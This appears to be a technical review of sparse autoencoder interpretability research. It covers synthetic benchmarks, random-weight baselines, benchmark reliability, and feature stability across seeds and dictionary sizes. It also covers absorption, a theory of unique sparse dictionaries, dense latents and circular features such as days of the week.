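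### Hierarchy and correlation

The features in that test were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features form trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and siblings are never active together. Features also have weaker correlations with one another. The standard test trains autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than any dictionary has atoms.

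The best autoencoders, which used Matryoshka training, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so a failure of that hypothesis can't explain the shortfall. The small dictionary may explain part of it, and logistic regression had the advantage of training on labels. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no L0 setting fixed both.

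In the benchmark, reconstruction can also improve as the atoms get worse. When there were fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, explained variance rose for autoencoders based on matching pursuit, but their matched cosine and F1 fell. Their more flexible encoder seems to use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error.

The ranking of variants depends on the training settings, so one artificial test can't show which variant is best. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four variants on the same artificial data with their own settings, and Matryoshka had the lowest matched cosine (0.31 at k = 20). TopK, which the original benchmark didn't include, had the highest (0.64).

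### Trained models with a partial answer key

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose neurons can serve as a reference. They trained it on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only the 8 most active stay on. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, the form a sparse autoencoder assumes. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, with an automated score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well.

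A sparse autoencoder trained on one block's output, with the correct number of latents and the correct k, had a normalised squared error of only 0.038. However, the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest atom was just 0.47. With random atoms, this average would be about 0.23.

A transcoder, a similar network that predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.71. It also did better with other values of k and other ways of enforcing sparsity. The transcoder has more information to use, because the input determines which neurons are active and the output may not reveal which ones are. For MLP blocks, using the input seems to help identify the right atoms.

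Board games are another partial check, because a model must track the board to predict legal moves. Shi and colleagues review a test by Adam Karvonen and others on a transformer trained on records of chess games. The best sparse autoencoders reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. On a transformer with random weights, the autoencoders scored 0.01, so success depends on what the model has learned.

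Even this test needed a control, because at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, the score was 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't.

### Random baselines on real embeddings

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good scores on real embeddings require learned directions. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

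- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the autoencoder trains.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the atoms train.

In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored close to full training: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. If the usual measures detected correct features, full training should have scored much higher than the baselines.

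However, these figures combine the results of different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK with L0 = 160 are:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline came close to full training on all three measures. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons had only three random seeds each, too few to show that the methods performed equally.

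The baselines show that high scores alone don't establish that the atoms are correct, since some of the 73,728 latents will track a common property by chance. But these results don't show that fully trained autoencoders have failed to learn real features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of the method.

### Replies to the random baselines

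The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random, because training can still turn its atoms toward features. An atom that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random atom typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, so training can increase it almost thirtyfold within the limit. By the paper's calculation, an atom has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature under this restriction, but one with a similarity of 0.6 may still be useful for detecting or editing the feature.

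Atoms don't seem to need to move far, though. An atom limited to a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Under this limit, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

Some of the close results in editing are uninformative. RAVEL averages change and preservation, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder autoencoder had an explained variance of 0 and performed exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The scores there and on layer 19 of Gemma are probably close because the methods barely worked. On layer 12, both full training and the soft-frozen decoder scored well above 0.5.

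In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Latents from random and trained transformers got similar interpretability scores. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports the same result in many settings across a wide range of model sizes.

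One likely reason is that a random transformer still preserves information about its input, so a latent can be interpretable simply because the text has patterns. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a reply from other interpretability researchers, who accept the result but attribute part of it to the automated method of describing latents. The chess test did distinguish trained from random transformers, probably because a model has to compute the pieces' positions from the moves.

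Tests of precise control also seem to separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They built a reference dictionary from labels for the two names and their order. They then tested how well changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing the whole embedding with one from a sentence with a different name or order.

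Sparse autoencoders gave less control than the reference dictionary. But Shi and colleagues report that frozen random dictionaries did worse than trained ones at this kind of task. The limit on the number of changes matters because, as Makelov and colleagues note, editing is trivial if one can change many random features at once.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench. It repeated each measurement on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training and, where possible, compared them with the truth on artificial data.

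Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did worst. Both metrics switch off latents associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Even with only 10 switched off, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

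Sparse probing did better, with a rank correlation with matched cosine between 0.48 and 0.87 for features the dictionary could capture. But with 16 latents, almost every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An autoencoder can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even when its atoms have large errors. The audit could not check interpretability scores or RAVEL against the truth, because both require real language.

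Many reported differences are also too small to trust. For single-latent probing, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the random-baseline test is smaller than that, although those figures are averages over three seeds. A version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.004, and Chanin found this version to be the most reliable measure.

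Even so, similar autoencoders are hard to tell apart. Among four Matryoshka variants, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is weak evidence that the atoms are correct.

### Sparse codes compared with plain linear probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to train a classifier, especially from few or unreliable examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They took embeddings from Gemma 2 9B, selected the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied directly to the embeddings.

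The researchers imitated someone choosing a method in practice, because trying many autoencoders and reporting the best would have favoured autoencoders. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this with and without autoencoders among the options.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. An autoencoder also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression on data with wrong labels. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the autoencoder often did worse.

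These results measure usefulness more than correctness. A sparse code contains no information that the embedding lacks, so a classifier with plenty of labels has little to gain from it. The result for scarce data is stronger evidence against autoencoders, because correct features should help most there. But a dictionary could have many correct atoms and still have none for the labelled property.

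Linear probes also have limits. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that if the concepts have linearly independent directions, any label that is linear in the code is also linear in the embedding. But the directions can't all be independent when there are more concepts than dimensions, which helps explain why linear probes did worse than FISTA on new combinations of concepts.

Simple methods can also be better than sparse dictionaries for causal editing. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 sparse dictionaries with a single direction, the difference between the average embeddings of two groups. One dictionary left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained, but 13 of the 15 steered the model less effectively than the single direction. The test covered only one target, and a dictionary may still be useful when nobody knows in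 advance what to look for.

### A minimal test protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new autoencoder and comparing each measure separately. Combined with the other results, this suggests a minimal protocol:

1. Train the autoencoder on artificial data with rare, correlated and hierarchical features. Report matched cosine and F1 for common and rare features separately, alongside explained variance.
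2. On real embeddings, train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings. Give the frozen decoder random atoms with the same covariance as the embeddings, which usually makes it a stronger baseline for reconstruction.
3. Repeat the interpretability test on a copy of the language model with random weights.
4. Use many datasets for sparse probing. For causal editing, limit the number of latents that can change, and report change and preservation separately.
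5. Use at least three random seeds, and don't interpret differences smaller than the measure's own noise.
6. Where labels are available, compare the results with logistic regression for detection and a difference in means for editing.

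## Whether the same directions return across dictionary sizes, data and random seeds

If a model builds its embeddings from one true set of atoms, separate dictionary training runs should find the same atoms. A new random seed changes only the dictionary's starting weights, so it shouldn't change which atoms are found. A larger dictionary should keep the atoms of a smaller one and add more. New training texts may change which atoms are common enough to find, but shouldn't change their directions.

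Researchers don't need to know the true atoms to check whether the same directions return, but the result doesn't settle whether those directions are correct. Separate training runs can learn the same wrong directions, for example when k is too small and every run mixes the same correlated features. Two dictionaries that are both too small can differ because each contains different correct atoms.

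### Different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. Both were trained on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

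Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run seems to miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

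Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, then computed how often each latent of one autoencoder had a match in the other 95. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared variants, all with 16,384 latents:

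| Variant | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU with an L1 penalty was the most stable method and the least accurate. This is a reason not to choose a method for its stability alone, since an autoencoder that always learned the same wrong atoms would get a perfect stability score.

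Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable latents reduced explained variance much less than switching off stable ones. This was true even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for these being active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be more superficial, with 39% using the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

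Stability distinguishes trained language models from random ones, which automated interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the agreement between seeds depends on something the language model has learned.

This agreement can disappear when k is too large. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Raising k to avoid mixed atoms can therefore make latents less stable, though the best k probably differs between models. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Activation frequency alone was a poor predictor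 (0.610).

### Larger dictionaries split features

In one early example of feature splitting, the smaller dictionary had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as characters, while a larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied splitting with eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that raised the error duplicated information it already represented. They found many latents of both kinds, so small dictionaries are incomplete, and part of a large dictionary repeats what a small one contains.

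Some of the repeated latents resembled several small latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six atoms, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine atoms, one for each combination, each input activates only one. Rewarding sparsity therefore favours a single "blue square" atom over separate "blue" and "square" atoms.

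They also trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first, to write each atom as a sparse sum of more basic directions. The atom for "Einstein" broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that atoms in large dictionaries can often be broken down further, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. But such a sum would describe Max Planck equally well, so it can't be the atom's whole meaning.

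### Absorption

Absorption is a less visible problem, because the general latent survives but has gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Latent 0 now stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom of latent 1 became the sum of the two features.

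The reconstruction is still perfect, and the coefficients add up to less. An input that contains both features needs two coefficients of 1 with the true atoms, for a total of 2, but only a single coefficient of 1.41 with the combined atom, scaled to length 1.

The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 detects tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it stays off for "short", and a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the atom, switching the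 latent off had little effect.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

### The case for one set of atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that all of this is compatible with a single set of atoms. Their theory starts from the definition of an (m, k, γ)-dictionary. This is a d × m matrix B of atoms with length 1, together with a function u that gives every input x a code, under two conditions:

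- u(x) has at most k non-zero coefficients, and none are negative.
- ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The second condition is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, and it makes the code unique once B is known. The theory assumes that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly for every input, where A and z form an (M, K, γ)-dictionary. M is therefore the true number of atoms, and K is the true sparsity bound.

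The first theorem concerns the uniqueness of the dictionary itself. It assumes that the codes are rich: for any K atoms, the codes that use only those atoms must vary so much that no finite set of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now take any other dictionary that meets the two conditions with the same γ and reproduces every embedding exactly. The theorem has three parts:

- It needs at least K active atoms for some input, however large it is.
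- If it has M atoms and a bound of K, it is A with the atoms in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, it needs at least 2K active atoms for some input.

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) illustrate the third part when K = 1. Every embedding then lies on one of three lines, one through each atom. The first two atoms can reproduce every embedding, but any embedding on the third line needs both of them, which is exactly 2K atoms.

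The coloured shapes aren't rich, so they don't contradict the first part, even though nine combined atoms can represent each shape with one active atom and the six true atoms need two. "Blue" and "square" always have the same strength in this example, so all blue squares lie on one line, which a single atom can cover. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, which no finite number of lines could cover. Richness also requires every pair of atoms to occur together, including "blue" and "red". Real features often exclude each other, so this is a strong assumption.

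The proof compares the subspaces that the two dictionaries span:

1. Take any K atoms of A. Every embedding they produce also has a sparse code over B, so it lies in one of finitely many subspaces. By richness, one of these must contain the whole span of the K atoms, so B needs at least K active atoms.
2. If B has the same size and bound as A, these subspaces match one to one. Two sets of K atoms that have just one atom in common span subspaces that meet in a line, and the corresponding subspaces of B meet in the same line. That line identifies one atom in each dictionary.
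3. If B has fewer than 2K active atoms, link each atom of A to the atoms of B in its code. Up to 2K atoms of A are linearly independent, so together they must link to at least as many atoms of B. But any K of them link to fewer than 2K. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts allow every atom of A to have its own partner in B, so B can't be smaller than A.

They also checked the theorems in Lean, a proof checker. The proof assumes an exact sparse representation, so it doesn't show that language models have atoms.

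### Frequent atoms first

Real autoencoders are probably too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct embeddings only approximately. Peng and colleagues address this with what they call the recovery principle. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, a dictionary of size m recovers the atom whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms except the m most frequent. C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. "Recovers" means that some learned atom has a cosine similarity above a chosen level η with the true one, and that some latent, with a suitable threshold, detects it with an F1 above η.

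In addition to the exact sparse representation, the theorem assumes that:

- the learned dictionary also meets the two conditions above, with the true bound K;
- its average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size;
- every input has exactly K active atoms;
- whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent with at least some fixed probability;
- for any set of active atoms, the strengths lie between 0 and 1, and no combination of strengths is extremely rare or extremely common.

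The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that keeps the m most frequent true atoms and drops the rest. The error of this second dictionary is at most K·T(m), so the learned dictionary's error must also be small, which means it must reconstruct the common sets of atoms accurately. For each such set, the proof shows that a single set of K learned atoms spans almost the same subspace. All the sets that contain "tennis" have only "tennis" in common, so the matching learned sets also have just one atom in common, and it must point in almost the same direction as "tennis".

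The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles that number. The constant C is a bigger problem. For K = 32, the construction in the proof makes C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the condition can hold only if the dictionary leaves out practically nothing. The theorem shows a bias towards frequent atoms, but it can't predict how many of them a real autoencoder will find.

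Simulations are more encouraging, although earlier synthetic tests had shown a bias towards frequent features. Peng and colleagues built 512-dimensional embeddings, each combining 8 of 4,096 atoms. In one setting with the correct k, 94 to 96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary closely matched the activity of a latent in every larger dictionary.

A third theorem covers hierarchies, where a child such as "jazz" occurs only with its parent "music". It applies to families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary has separate latents that detect the parent and each child in the most frequent families.

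The theorem seems to rule out absorption under its assumption that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. To absorb "music", the "jazz" atom has to include some of the music direction, and the "music" coefficient has to shrink to compensate. If jazz is sometimes much stronger than music, that coefficient would have to become negative, which the definition forbids. In the four-feature experiment, both strengths were always 1, so the coefficient could fall to exactly zero. Absorption in a large dictionary may therefore depend on how closely a model ties the two strengths together.

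### Ninety million texts

The theory predicts that small dictionaries have atoms that persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data agree on atoms common in both datasets, and that large dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and reference passages. For each model they trained TopK autoencoders at nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 128 as the size grew.

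For the first prediction, they matched atoms one to one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An atom was persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. For Gemini, they also trained second copies at three sizes with a new seed:

| Latents | Gemini: matched in a new seed | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
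| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the atoms at size 4,096 therefore return in all five larger dictionaries, which is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries split every feature into finer ones. When the researchers retrained the size-4,096 dictionaries with k = 128, 59% and 64% of the atoms still persisted, so the result isn't an artefact of raising k. Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At sizes of 16,384 and above, frequency alone predicted persistence with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92, much better than it predicted stability across seeds in *Neighbor Crowding*.

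But a similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose. Random directions are almost never this similar, so the matches aren't accidents, but the threshold allows angles of up to about 45°. An atom for "tree" has a similarity of 0.707 with an equal mixture of "tree" and a perpendicular "sidewalk", so the test would count the two as the same. Peng and colleagues took the threshold from Paulo and Belrose and also tried values from 0.5 to 0.8, but even 0.8 allows angles of up to about 37°. Matching latents by their activity is a useful second check. By that measure, 60% of Gemini's latents and 66% of Nemotron's persisted at size 4,096.

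For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four parts of it, such as the data sets with and without material from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of dictionaries. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%.

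The directions do agree across dictionaries, but the comparison with principal components makes that agreement look stronger than it is. Principal components are an easy baseline, because those with nearly equal variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Some pairs also share texts, since the full collection includes the four parts. However, changing only the seed leaves many atoms unmatched in large dictionaries, so differences in data can't explain all the disagreement.

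### A letter that vanishes and returns

Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction on three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, they picked the best latent on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. Average F1 at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

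Some parents got worse before they got better. The best latent for words that begin with "a" covered these shares of the test words in three Gemini dictionaries:

| Latents | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most of these words, and each of their atoms included some of the general "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the general latent reappeared and the specific ones remained.

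The limited number of latents explains the pattern. Suppose every text about pets mentions either a cat or a dog. With one latent, the best atom is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and the latent is active for every text about pets. With two, the best atoms are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so neither latent is active for all of these texts. With three, "pet", "cat" and "dog" can each have a latent, but every text then needs two active latents instead of one.

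That last step depends on k as well as on size. When the researchers trained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128, like the largest ones, the dip disappeared. Much of what looks like splitting may therefore come from setting k too low, which would also fit the higher absorption that Chanin and colleagues found at low L0.

### The "transform" latent

One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 is an example of a mixture that can separate. It is active for a question about data transformation, an article on electrical transformers and a sentence about the voice actors of Optimus Prime, a character in the Transformers films.

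Peng and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit to write its atom as a sum of atoms from the dictionary of 131,072. Seventeen atoms gave a cosine similarity of 0.975. These had the five largest positive coefficients:

| Apparent meaning in the large dictionary | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| transformation in general | 0.68 |
| the Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| change | 0.17 |
| electrical transformers | 0.16 |
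| geometric and matrix transformations | 0.06 |

The large dictionary's latents are also more selective. For example, the question "who does optimus prime fight in transformers autobots" activates the latent for the Transformers franchise but none of the other four.

A good fit with so few atoms is unlikely to be luck. By a rough estimate, 17 atoms from a random dictionary of this size would capture only about 13% of a random direction's squared length, compared with 95% here. But the example also shows that the matching threshold is loose. If the components are nearly perpendicular, the mixed atom has a similarity of about 0.68 with the atom for transformation in general, just below the threshold.

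Leask and colleagues explain latents from large dictionaries as combinations of more basic directions that resemble latents from small dictionaries, while Peng and colleagues explain a small-dictionary latent as a mixture of large-dictionary ones. Both explanations are mathematically possible. The selective latents are evidence for the second in the case of "transform", but the researchers treat the atoms of the largest dictionary only as stand-ins for true ones, and a dictionary of a million latents might split those atoms again.

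### The atoms that don't match

Two Gemini dictionaries with 32,768 latents each differed only in their random seed, yet 45% of the atoms in one had no match in the other. According to the atomic theory, the unmatched atoms are rare ones, which a dictionary of limited size is not guaranteed to include. If so, the unmatched share of any given set of atoms should shrink as dictionaries and training data grow.

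Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on linear dependence between features. They generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different seeds found similar planes. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the data don't determine which ones the autoencoder learns. This case violates the condition with γ, which the atomic theory assumes.

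Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 works this way. Its unstable atoms occupied fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the subspace from one seed fitted the unstable atoms of other seeds well. But that subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and subspaces that large overlap substantially by chance. There is clearer evidence that rarity is not the only cause, because as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

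## When single directions with a fixed bound are the wrong model

More data would not have helped autoencoders agree on the 20 features that shared a plane, because single directions were the wrong model for those features. A k-sparse code over single atoms assumes that each feature has one direction and that few features are active on most inputs. The usual training methods also assume that one matrix multiplication can detect every active feature, and that the codes of neighbouring inputs are unrelated. Real embeddings violate all four assumptions to some extent.

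### Features that are active on most inputs

A feature that is always active takes up one of the k places in every code. Trained autoencoders have latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these latents are a by-product of training, and some add penalties to remove them, as Gemma Scope 2 did.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the embeddings and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training alone produced dense latents, the new autoencoder should have had about as many as before, but it had far fewer. Removing the span of an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect.

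So the cause lies in the embeddings, but a dense latent still isn't necessarily a feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, because dense latents are so often active together, they may span the right subspace without pointing along the right directions in it.

Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Coefficients can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. It makes more sense to read such a pair as one signed coordinate than as two features.

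Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs between texts | steering the model's output |
| Nullspace | in some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | removing the direction changes that uncertainty |
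| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUROC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers |
| Principal component | the main direction of variation | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these are dense because they carry information that a model needs at every token, such as how far the token is into the sentence, which helps predict a full stop.

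Context-binding latents are the hardest to fit into a dictionary. One pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's embeddings towards one latent or the other, and a language model judged which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the strongest pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Because a latent's apparent meaning changes while its direction stays the same, a fixed label can't describe it, though there could still be a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

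The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Sun and colleagues suggest that future autoencoders could reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. One way to write such a model is

f(x) = Uc(x) + Az(x),

where U has a few columns that every input can use, with coefficients of either sign, and only z(x) has to be sparse.

### Features with more than one dimension

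The days of the week, which lie on a circle, are the standard example of a feature that needs a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into parts that are never active together. A circle splits in neither way, because each coordinate limits the other to two values and both are usually non-zero.

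Grouping the atoms of existing autoencoders by cosine similarity, then reconstructing embeddings from one group at a time, can reveal features that need more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. But few of the other groups formed interpretable shapes, out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

They then tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the embedding of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions.

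When L0 is kept low, an autoencoder tends to split a circle among many latents that each cover a small range of values. Two perpendicular atoms span the plane, but almost every point on the circle needs both. A ring of atoms can represent each point with one active latent and a small error. With m evenly spaced atoms, the nearest one is at most an angle of π/m away, so the error is at most sin(π/m) times the radius. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 atoms for a circle and almost 500 for a sphere.

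*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved feature. In capture, a few atoms span the feature's subspace and are active together for every value. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping atoms are active at once, and no small group of them represents the whole feature.

For layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the result was mostly dilution. When the researchers added latents one by one to reconstruct curved features such as years and temperatures, accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the feature occupies. For years, some latents tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Looking at one of these latents would not reveal that the model places years along a curve.

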